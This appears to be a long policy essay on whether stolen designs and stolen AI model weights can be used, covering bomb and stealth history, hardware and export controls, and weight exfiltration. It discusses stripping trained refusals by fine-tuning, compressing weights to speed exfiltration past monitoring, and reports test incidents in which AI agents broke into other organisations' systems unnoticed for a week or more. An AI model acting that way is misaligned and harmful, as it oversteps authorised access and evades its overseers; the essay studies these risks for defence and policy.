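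### Copying with the inventors' help

If skill travels with people, Britain should have found the bomb easier to build than the Soviet Union did. More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos. When the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, these scientists wrote a manual from memory, hoping to reproduce the bomb without repeating the laboratory's work. Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying, which nobody in Britain yet suspected, had kept the details fresh in his mind.

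Britain took five years, from 1947 to 1952, to build and test its bomb, although its team included people who had helped to build the first one. These veterans could pass on only the work they had done themselves. They could list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The precisely shaped blocks of explosive shrank unevenly as they cooled, and the team never solved the problem, so it filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The British also changed the American design at the centre of the bomb to make assembly in flight safer, because they did not want a bomber to take off with a complete weapon on board. A shortage of money and the reluctance of other government departments to release skilled staff account for part of the delay.

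Later programmes had similar trouble. American officials said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had already tested, but that the Pakistanis still took several years to master implosion. One official remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies, but by 1991 it had neither enough uranium nor a finished design. Inspectors found that it was short of skilled staff, but it had also lost its reactor to an Israeli air raid ten years earlier.

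Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* adds an American case. The United States founded the Livermore laboratory in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Livermore could read everything Los Alamos had written, but its first two bombs fizzled, and one left the test tower standing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Livermore was deliberately trying new materials. A laboratory that had copied the existing design might have done better.

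Each foreign programme's first test seems to have worked after enough preparation, which counts against the tacit knowledge explanation. The teams had never built a bomb, and in several cases had never met anyone who had. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had.

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore draw a limited conclusion. Tacit knowledge works like friction, so stolen instructions make building a bomb easier but do not make it easy. They decline to say how many months or years it adds, because almost every programme had to make its own nuclear material and nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. They also accept that a group with stolen material and modest ambitions might manage a crude bomb without most of this skill. (Their own interest was in disarmament. If the last designers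 died without training successors, they argued, the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb.)

Dennis, writing in a CIA journal, calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. It delays a determined state and gives others time to react. States can also acquire this knowledge legitimately. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreign experts, but sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear laboratories.

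The barrier can also shrink as equipment improves. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had an unusually skilled technician. Now a laboratory can buy a PCR machine, and the technician only has to learn to use it.

### Stealth after its cover was gone

Stealth aircraft reflect so little radar energy that air defences detect them late or not at all. The relevant measure is radar cross-section, σ, which expresses in square metres how large an aircraft looks to radar. The distance R at which a radar can detect it follows

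R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Detection distance varies with the fourth root of radar cross-section, so cutting the distance to a tenth requires cutting the cross-section to a ten-thousandth. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set that goal in 1974. Their programme led to Lockheed's F-117, a small attack aircraft, and Northrop's B-2, a long-range bomber.

Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, reports that the Soviets knew of the US stealth programme by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies, because they had read about it in trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. The Pentagon gave the programme its highest level of classification only in 1976. It admitted in 1980 that stealth existed, but did not acknowledge the F-117 until November 1988, seven years after the aircraft first flew and five years after it entered service.

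The Soviets knew about the programme early, and one of its key ideas had come from their own research. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, had filled an important gap in the theory of how objects scatter radar waves and published the work openly. The US Air Force translated it, and the American designers, especially Northrop's, used it.

Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section varied too much to show how well the aircraft worked. They ran from 5.0 down to 0.000001 square metres, a factor of five million. Detection distance varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so the distances differed by a factor of about 47. A planner deciding where to put radars could do little with estimates that far apart. The CIA did not entirely mind the leaks, because the press mixed fact with fantasy and Soviet analysts had to separate the two.

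The aircraft were also hard to build. Designers needed computer programs to calculate how a shape would scatter radar waves, and the resulting shapes were often so unstable that a pilot could fly them only with a computer making constant corrections. Workers had to make the surfaces to unprecedented tolerances, and the properties of the radar-absorbing coatings changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. At both companies, designers and production staff worked in the same building, so the people making a part could tell the designer when it was impossible to make.

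Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's advanced projects division, had made a similar claim about an earlier aircraft, the SR-71 spy plane. He said the Soviets could not have reproduced it even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld the titanium. Nobody tested the claim, and it underrated Soviet industry, which built submarines with titanium hulls. But a shipyard that can weld thick hull plates may still be unable to make the thin, heat-resistant skin of an aircraft that flies at three times the speed of sound, and it could not have learned how from blueprints.

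Secrecy was still useful after 1975. It hid performance and manufacturing methods, and it let Lockheed build its first prototype in 20 months without many auditors looking on. But security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2, and classification rules put a barrier between the bomber's design offices and its shop floor, which hampered the exchange that made the aircraft possible.

In January 1991, about sixteen years after the Soviets learned of the stealth programme, F-117s bombed Baghdad and Iraq's radar-based defences could not detect them. Stealth kept most of its value after the adversary knew about it, whereas Ultra would probably have ended if Germany had become certain of it. How much of stealth's lasting value was due to manufacturing is uncertain, because the Soviet Union never had the chance to make a long, well-funded attempt to build stealth aircraft. It was running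 out of money and collapsed that same year.

### Can a state hack its way past complexity?

China had a fast-growing economy, access to foreign technology, and spies who could copy files over the internet. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that these advantages were not enough for China to catch up, because weapons have become so complex that stealing a design saves much less than it used to.

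They argue that imitation is worthwhile under two conditions. The imitator must have enough "absorptive capacity", meaning the laboratories, factories and trained people needed to use someone else's knowledge, and the knowledge must be of a kind that spreads. They believe complexity has undermined both. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If any two parts can interfere with each other, n parts give n(n − 1)/2 possible conflicts, or about 45,000 for 300 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never interact, so the formula overstates the work, but it shows why checking an aircraft gets harder much faster than the number of parts grows. Software adds to the problem. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

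Know-how has also spread across more people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so one defector could supply only a fraction of what they knew. Factories have become more specialised too. The spy ring of John Walker, a US Navy man, gave the Soviet Union information on how to make the navy's quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to use it.

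Even the original maker can lose the ability to make something. When the United States needed more of a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, it found that it had kept few records of the production process and that nearly all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing China with Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every earlier one obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had ignored intelligence about the new ship and held back research on turbines. Germany still matched the British design within three to five years. Its shipyards could draw on Krupp's steel and a strong chemical industry because those firms' knowledge also applied to battleships.

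China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, hoping to match the American F-22. Twenty years later its J-20 was in service, but Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior to the F-22. If stealing designs made imitation easy, China should have succeeded quickly, because it had more money than Germany and far better access to its rival's secrets.

Two cases are not enough to support the whole argument. German heavy industry was already among the best in the world in 1906, while China in the 1990s could build only old Soviet aircraft designs. One would expect a country so far behind to catch up slowly even if weapons had not become more complex. Gilli and Gilli would answer that civilian industry no longer helps much, because few businesses need the precision that a stealth aircraft requires. They point to Japan, a leader in high technology that had worked with the United States on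 weapons for decades. Its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 on which it was based and cost at least twice as much. Japan supports their argument better than China does, because it did not start from a weak industrial base.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place may be worth little when aircraft and radar compete directly, because a few loose fasteners can make an aircraft detectable. They also emphasised how slowly stealth had spread. The scientific explanation had been in print since 1962, Russian and Chinese experts had examined the wreck of an F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999, and China had been hacking American contractors since the 2000s. Yet in 2019 no country besides the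 United States had an aircraft equal to the F-22 or the B-2. China's J-20 had weak engines and trouble with its flight-control software.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged the argument in the journal that had published it, and Gilli and Gilli replied there in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). The original article had criticised Horowitz's views, among others. He had written that specific technologies were not difficult to copy, and that military equipment might become increasingly "lootable" as armed forces relied more on commercial technology. Gilli and Gilli have the better case when a weapon depends on machines and skills that only a few arms makers possess, but Horowitz's position becomes stronger the more a weapon relies on software and parts that anyone can buy.

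By 2026 their claim that China would not catch up "any time soon" looked less secure. China had replaced the J-20's Russian engines with Chinese ones. It showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, at an air show in November 2024, and two new tailless combat aircraft appeared over Chinese cities a month later. Outsiders cannot tell from photographs what an aircraft's radar cross-section is or how long its engines last, so they do not know whether any of these equal the best American aircraft. But China, which could not make a good fighter engine in the 1990s, now designs several advanced aircraft at once. Complexity seems to have delayed China by a decade or two, during which it built up the absorptive capacity it had lacked.

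This is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's explanation, but not with a confident reading of their forecast. They claimed that a thief without the right industry could not do much with what it stole, not that theft was useless. As the thief's industry improves, old stolen files may become more useful, provided the design is still worth copying.

Their article also played down AI, which they thought could complement the creativity and intuition of human designers but not replace them. That was reasonable in 2019, but AI systems have since taken over a large share of software engineering. Flight software was one of China's main weaknesses, so this part of the barrier may be falling. The need for knowledge gained by ruining castings and turbine blades will probably remain a barrier for longer.

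### An input, not the product

Fuchs's description, the Walker ring's propeller data and the files that China copied were all inputs to production. The recipients still had to make the plutonium, cut the metal or debug the aircraft, and that work protected the designs' owners after secrecy had failed. The protection was strongest when the recipients lacked something they could neither buy nor quickly learn, and weaker when they already had the factories or had twenty years to build them.

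An AI developer's training methods are inputs in the same sense. Model weights are the finished product of training.

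## What would a thief still need to use stolen weights?

A country that stole the design of an atomic bomb still had to make the plutonium. The comparable step for an AI model is training, which requires tens of thousands of chips for a frontier model, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. A thief who steals the weights skips both the training and the research behind it, and only has to get the model running.

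Weights are therefore closer to a finished machine than to a blueprint. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, describes them as the developer's accumulated investment "in a compact, executable form". The best comparison is probably a compiled computer program, which anyone with the right computer can run, although it does not show how the programmers wrote it. For a frontier model, the right computer is expensive. RAND thought that, besides the weights, a thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture. In practice a thief would need more, but most of the extra items are small, cheap or public.

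### The parts outside the file

A thief would need the model's tokenizer, the table that assigns numbers to the tokens the model works on. With the wrong table, the model would receive nonsense. The table is tiny compared with the weights, though, and the developer needs a copy wherever it turns users' text into tokens. OpenAI has published the tokenizers for many of its models.

A thief can also work out much of the architecture from the weights. The forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that the file lists blocks of numbers with their sizes, and often a descriptive name for each. An engineer can use these to reconstruct the layers. The sizes don't reveal some choices, such as the activation function, a simple formula applied to numbers as they pass through a layer. But developers mostly use one of a few standard formulas,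 so the thief can try each on ordinary text and measure the error, L, as the developer did in training. The right formula should give the lowest error. Each attempt is quick and costs almost nothing, whereas Soviet bomb designers had to cast explosives and set them off to check a guess.

A thief would need longer to reconstruct a secret and unusual architecture. But the code that defines it is tiny compared with a terabyte of weights, and a thief who can copy the weights can probably copy the code too. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay on attackers' motives, Banerjee expects anyone who gets the weights to have also taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets.

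A thief would need serving software, which loads the weights onto the chips, divides the work among them and groups users' requests so that less computing capacity sits idle. Free programs do this for open-weight models, and engineers could adapt one to a stolen model. The developer's own software would be faster, but it might not run on the thief's chips. Anthropic, for example, rents large numbers of chips designed by Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia's. Engineers would have to rewrite code made for those chips before it could run on Chinese hardware.

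### How much hardware does one copy need?

Take a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model with a trillion weights. AI accelerators are chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Each has its own fast memory, and the model runs quickly only if all its weights fit in the memory of the chips that share it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so the number of chips needed is

1,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 3.5

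Four chips would hold the model and leave about 150 gigabytes free, which is tight because the chips also have to store working data for every conversation in progress. The usual unit is a server with eight chips. Supermicro, an American manufacturer, makes one with 2.3 terabytes of accelerator memory, which leaves 1.3 terabytes for working data.

Exxact, a computer vendor, lists a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs at $413,237 before shipping and tax. The server draws about 15.5 kilowatts, so a year's electricity would cost around $14,000 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, not including cooling. A thief could instead rent a similar machine from DataPacket, whose *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* starts at $40,228 a month.

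Chinese chips could also run a stolen model. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, has 144 gigabytes of memory in its full version. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000, half that of a B300. At that price, sixteen of them would cost the same as eight B300s, about $320,000 for the chips alone, and would match them in memory and in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory. The B300s would still have more than three times the arithmetic power, and better software to exploit it. But bandwidth is often the tighter limit when a model generates an answer, because the chips have to read the weights again for each new token.

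Bandwidth also gives a rough ceiling on output. Eight B300s can read 64 terabytes a second between them, so they can read a one-terabyte model at most 64 times a second. Each reading can produce one token for every conversation in progress. With b conversations at once, the ceiling is

64 × b tokens per second

With 80 conversations, that comes to 5,120 tokens a second, or almost 4,000 words. Imperfect software lowers the real figure. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so they can exceed this ceiling when few conversations are in progress.

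### From one copy to a rival service

The same arithmetic gives a rough price for larger operations. An agent here means a copy of the model that works through a task on its own and writes text continuously, so one server can run 80 agents.

| Use | Eight-chip servers | Price of servers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, up to 80 conversations | 1 | $0.4 million | 15 kW |
| 10,000 agents | 125 | $52 million | 1.9 MW |
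| 10 million users, each receiving 10,000 tokens a day | about 230 | $95 million | 3.6 MW |
| As much power as OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025 | about 123,000 | $51 billion | 1.9 GW |

The first three rows are optimistic. They assume that servers run at full capacity and demand is steady, and they leave out buildings, networks and the computing needed to read long prompts. Real costs could be several times higher. Even at ten times the price, 10,000 agents would cost about half a billion dollars, which a large state could afford to spend on searching for flaws in other countries' software.

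The last row is a different kind of figure because it covers a company's total computing power, including research and training as well as serving customers. Its source, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million. These totals are growing fast. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. The newest equipment is even more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts the price of a rack of 72 next-generation chips at up to $8.8 million.

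A thief would therefore struggle to take over the developer's business. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI on price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. If OpenAI had not yet released the stolen model, it could do so and win the customers back. Selling access would also risk exposing the theft. A developer can train a model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious new service. An intelligence agency that kept the model to itself would avoid both problems.

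### Do export controls keep the chips out of reach?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) smuggled into China by then, roughly a third of the country's total.

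That implies a national total of about two million, not much more than OpenAI had alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two higher estimates. One analyst counted chips and estimated access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million. A colleague who hadn't seen that result estimated how much computing China's AI workloads required, and got 2.8 million. The second method involved a lot of guessing, and the colleague accepted that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

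The exact total matters little for a small operation. The 10,000 agents in the table need 1,000 chips, or about 4,000 H100-equivalents if those chips match the average of Nvidia's 2026 production. That is about 0.2 percent of even the lower estimate for China.

Smuggling on this scale is also hard to hide in trade statistics. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compared what Taiwan reports sending to China with what China reports receiving from Taiwan. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it, so a server that goes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. China's figure for the server trade was 75 times Taiwan's. Ordinary servers account for some of the gap, but the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, about what an eight-chip AI server costs. From the trade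 statistics and private data, Nanos and colleagues concluded that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls announced a rule tightening them to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

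Chinese companies expect this to hurt. Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, partly because of the controls and partly because the software for Chinese chips is still maturing.

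Domestic production will not fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together would have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories cannot yet make in large quantities. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from 6 times China's total to 12. By 2030 the advantage could be 5 to 17 times, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grew. Under a more permissive policy, it would peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

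These differences matter a great deal for a country that wants to serve its whole economy or train the next frontier model, but they would not stop an intelligence service from getting a thousand chips, because it can requisition chips already in the country. A stolen model that is better than the domestic one it replaces can often run on the same machines.

Chip export controls may even make theft more attractive. A chip shortage hinders a company training its own model on tens of thousands of chips much more than it hinders an agency running a stolen model on eight. American models also become more worth stealing as Chinese developers fall further behind.

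### Who already has the skill?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that no theft of weights from a closed model had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The best evidence about how a thief would use stolen weights comes from open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, in July 2025. Engineers who can train and serve a model of that size have already solved most of the problems that a stolen one would pose.

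Chinese companies have also learned to work with domestic chips. In the Korean news report *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, 정 (2026) reports that China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion weights on 8,192 Huawei chips and then ran it on Chinese hardware. Its engineers adapted the model and the training system to the chips, which raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent. Meituan, a delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. A Beijing institute's system software now supports 35 AI chips from 21 manufacturers, so developers have less code to rewrite when they change hardware.

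Much of this comes from Chinese state media, which have a reason to advertise success. The same report includes more persuasive evidence from Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese start-up MiniMax, who complained that a shortage of computing power was the biggest constraint on his company's M4 model and gave the model 50 out of 100. His team had redesigned the whole system, from the model's structure to the hardware, to use computing power more efficiently. This suggests that China is shorter of chips than of skilled engineers.

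A country without such companies would find this harder, but its engineers could practise before any theft by legally downloading an open-weight model of similar size and learning to run it. Novice bomb designers could not get a working bomb to practise on. Tacit knowledge still affects speed and reliability, and a stolen model may perform worse than expected at first because the thief lacks the search tools and instructions that the developer built around it. A competent team can work on these problems while running the model.

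### From running a model to replacing it

Removing the safeguards takes a little more work than running the model. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and staff who watch for abuse, are separate from the weights, so the thief doesn't face them. Others, such as refusing to help build a weapon, are trained into the model. Bengio and colleagues report that people can undo this training in open-weight models by training them further on harmful examples, and that stolen models would carry similar risks.

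Adjusting every weight takes more memory than running the model. Common training methods need roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights, which would fill seven of the eight-chip servers. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves each original grid of weights, W, unchanged and learns a small correction:

W + BA

If W is 10,000 by 10,000, it contains 100 million numbers. If B is 10,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 10,000, together they contain 320,000, or about 0.3 percent as many. The method has been public for years and requires none of the developer's secrets.

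Further training works best when it unlocks an ability the model already has. If the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, the thief has to supply it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, although it may remove some useful abilities. Filtering would hinder a criminal group more than a state that has its own weapons scientists.

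Building a successor to the stolen model depends much more on knowledge that the weights file doesn't contain. Most open-weight developers keep their training code and data private, so companies that download their models can run and adjust them but cannot repeat the training. A thief would be in the same position. Banerjee thinks weights reveal the architecture and little else about the research, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. In that case, the thief could ask the model about them. A reader of Banerjee's essay doubted that current models' training data included such secrets.

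Stolen weights still give a thief shortcuts to building its own models. The thief can continue training from them instead of from random ones, which keeps the benefit of the training the developer paid for. It can also generate as many answers as its chips allow and train other models on them, without the account checks and usage limits that hinder distillation by people who don't have the weights.

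The largest shortcut would be a model that can do AI research. Banerjee imagines a state stealing an unreleased model that speeds up such research fivefold, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. Chips would limit the gain, however. Suppose half of a project's time goes on thinking and coding, which the model makes five times faster, and the other half on experiments that must wait for chips. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

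1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/5) ≈ 1.7

A good model might also design experiments that need fewer chips, so the real gain could be larger. But a rival with the same model and ten times the chips could run many more experiments.

### Has the old barrier gone?

People who fear theft most can argue that weights bypass the barrier that protected bombs and stealth aircraft, because the finished model already contains the result of the developer's skill and the thief does not have to recover that skill. The evidence about hardware and engineers supports them on running a model and stripping its safeguards. Soon after the theft, a state could cause any harm that requires only a few thousand AI agents.

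The opposing view is that, in the longer term, stealing one model gives a country only a one-time gain. To keep up, it has to build the next model itself or steal again. Building one requires chips, training methods and people who know how to use them. Gilli and Gilli's point about absorptive capacity applies here, although China has far more of it in AI than it had in fighter engines in the 1990s.

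Rhodium Group describes a dispute over how much the next generation of models matters. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect AI that can build its own successors to arrive, possibly within months, and want the United States to use its lead in computing power before then. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others regard such AI as ordinary progress and argue that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance. If Anthropic is right, a thief who stole such a model would start with the same model as its developer but perhaps a sixth or a twelfth of the computing power to develop it further. The thief might soon fall behind again, though it would still have a very capable model.

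The two remaining obstacles are chips and know-how, and the need for chips looks likely to last longer. As models take over more of the research, a thief can get some of the missing expertise by running the stolen model, but it can't get more of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need that way.

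## What changes when the secret is a file that can be copied perfectly?

Chips and know-how matter only once the thief has the file, and stealing a file differs from most earlier espionage. Klaus Fuchs could pass on only what he had seen, understood and written down. A courier carried his papers from New Mexico to New York, and scientists in Moscow had to check them and work out what was missing. Even the British veterans of Los Alamos, who were free to write down everything they remembered, had gaps in their knowledge.

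A thief who copies a weights file gets everything in it, including what the developer has not managed to interpret, and the copy works even if nobody understands its contents. The thief can check the copy with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that almost certainly changes if a single bit does. Further copies are as good as the original. The amount of information taken is also new. Kurchatov's 3,000 pages of intelligence, at about 3,000 characters a page, would come to nine megabytes of text, less than a hundred-thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model.

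Long before computer networks existed, spies photographed documents and put them back, so nothing was missing to alert the owner. But an owner who learned of the theft could sometimes make the stolen material worthless by changing a war plan or a cipher, as Germany could have done with Enigma. An AI developer can cancel a stolen password or key, but it cannot make a copied model stop working.

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not reach the ones that people had already saved. The leak shows how little an owner can do once weights are public, but it is weak evidence about how hard it is to break into a developer, because Meta had already given the weights to outsiders.

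A state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, which would slow their spread. But another state or a criminal group could steal that state's copy, and the developer would have no control over how well it was protected.

### Theft from a distance

Soviet intelligence needed someone the Americans would admit to Los Alamos. Such people were rare, and every meeting with a courier put them at risk of arrest. A hacker may need only a network path. Hackers usually take over one account or machine, use it to reach others with more privileges, find the data and send it out. Defenders may notice them at each step, but hackers never have to enter the building, can work from a country that will not extradite them, and can try again after a failure.

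A break-in at OpenAI, disclosed in September 2026, shows how cheap the early steps can be. Three security researchers in India from a small firm called Hacktron carried it out (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They used Anthropic's Claude to combine two flaws in OpenAI's systems and spent less than $3,000 on AI use (Kanchwala, *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, 2026).

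The security experts reached an OpenAI discussion forum and at least one employee's ChatGPT account. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the account led them to information about where OpenAI stored and managed its source code. They also got into an internal code repository and demonstrated this by making a pull request (a proposed code change) through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By their own account, they got from the first discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours. They told OpenAI, which responded promptly and paid them a $6,500 reward.

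The researchers did not report reaching any model weights. A careful developer keeps weights on separate systems from its code repositories, with separate permissions. A hostile intruder could have used the source code to study those systems and look for further flaws. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how far that would have led, because the researchers reported what they had found instead of continuing.

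An attacker can also get in through a supplier, without a spy on the premises. Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) describes how a tool inside OpenAI downloaded a malicious update during routine work on 31 March 2026, after hackers took over the account of a developer of popular open-source software. OpenAI used the tool to sign its Mac applications, so the hackers might have obtained a certificate that would make fake OpenAI applications look genuine. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of this. Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group, which may not have been after OpenAI in particular.

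### How much time does size buy?

RAND counted the size of the weights in the defender's favour, and simple arithmetic shows how much it helps. Sending S bytes over a connection that carries B bits a second takes

t = 8S ÷ B

seconds, because a byte is eight bits. For a one-terabyte model that comes to 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second it is 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. A developer that holds outgoing traffic to the lower rate has more than a week to notice the theft and cut the connection.

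Interrupting the theft of a model's weights still helps, even late in the transfer. Soviet scientists could use a page about explosives without the rest of the bomb design, but a language model passes every token through all its layers. If many layers are missing, the model works badly or not at all until somebody retrains it.

Text takes up so little room that the limit can be very low. The eight-chip server described earlier could produce at most about 5,120 tokens a second with 80 conversations, or roughly 23 kilobytes of text. At that rate, a thief would need about 500 days to copy out a terabyte, even using the whole connection. But a popular service has many such servers. Ten million users who each receive 10,000 tokens a day get about 450 gigabytes in total, so a limit on the service as a whole would be far too loose without a limit on each server. The developer also needs some fast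 connections, such as those for copying a new model to its data centres, and a thief will look for them.

The nine days help only if somebody notices the theft within that time. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and data. OpenAI did not know until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the earliest dated from April. OpenAI's delay would have used up most of the nine days, and Anthropic's delay of about three months was far longer. Developers may watch their weights more closely than their test environments, so these delays are not estimates of how long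 a theft would go unnoticed.

Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone inside the building from copying the weights onto a portable drive, and a terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

### Making the file smaller

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much this would help with exfiltration, which means copying data out of a protected system without permission. They assume that the intruder has already reached the unencrypted weights, has nobody on the premises, and must hide the stolen data in the service's normal output. The transfer then takes

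T = M × c ÷ R

days, where M is the model's size, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, and R is the amount of data the thief can hide in a day. If defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability

(1 − p)^T

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this by compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retraining it on about 0.01 percent as much text as its developer had used. The repaired model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 56.5 percent for the original. A model with random weights scored 25.6 percent after the same retraining, about as well as guessing, so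 the retraining alone could not explain the result.

Brown and colleagues conclude that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting the transfer from months to days. The lower figure is better supported. When they cut a model with 7 billion weights to about 1.5 bits each, its exam score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, although this model got only a twentieth as much retraining. The model they compressed most had 70 billion weights, which stayed numerically close to the originals, but Brown and colleagues did not fully test what it could still do. They also did not test any model on the long, difficult tasks for which a state would want a frontier model.

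How much the file shrinks also depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each weight. A one-terabyte model with a trillion weights uses 8 bits per weight, half as many as the models in the study, so compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would make the file about seven times smaller.

| Outgoing speed | One terabyte | Compressed to 144 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
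| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 32 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days |

A developer that planned on having nine days might therefore have little more than one.

The chance of detection matters as much as the compression. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, which is a guess. With their 3.6-terabyte model and their highest estimate of what a thief could hide in a service that sends text and images, the theft takes about 118 days without compression and less than four days with 32-fold compression. At the assumed 0.1 percent, the thief succeeds 89 percent of the time without compression and more than 99 percent with it, so compression hardly matters. If the daily chance were 5 percent, success would fall to about 0.2 percent without compression but only to 83 percent with it, so monitoring good enough to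 stop the slow theft could still miss the fast one.

These figures may make theft look easier than it would be. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the figures leave out the extra risk of detection from more intense activity, and the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which defenders might notice.

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of changing the weights to protect them. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 percent. Another method regularly alters the weights in ways that cancel out, so the model behaves the same but pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. An attacker who understands the mathematics can undo some of this, although recovering a whole model proved much harder than recovering one layer. The most successful method was a forensic watermark, which hides 128 bits in the weights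 to record when and where the developer made that copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

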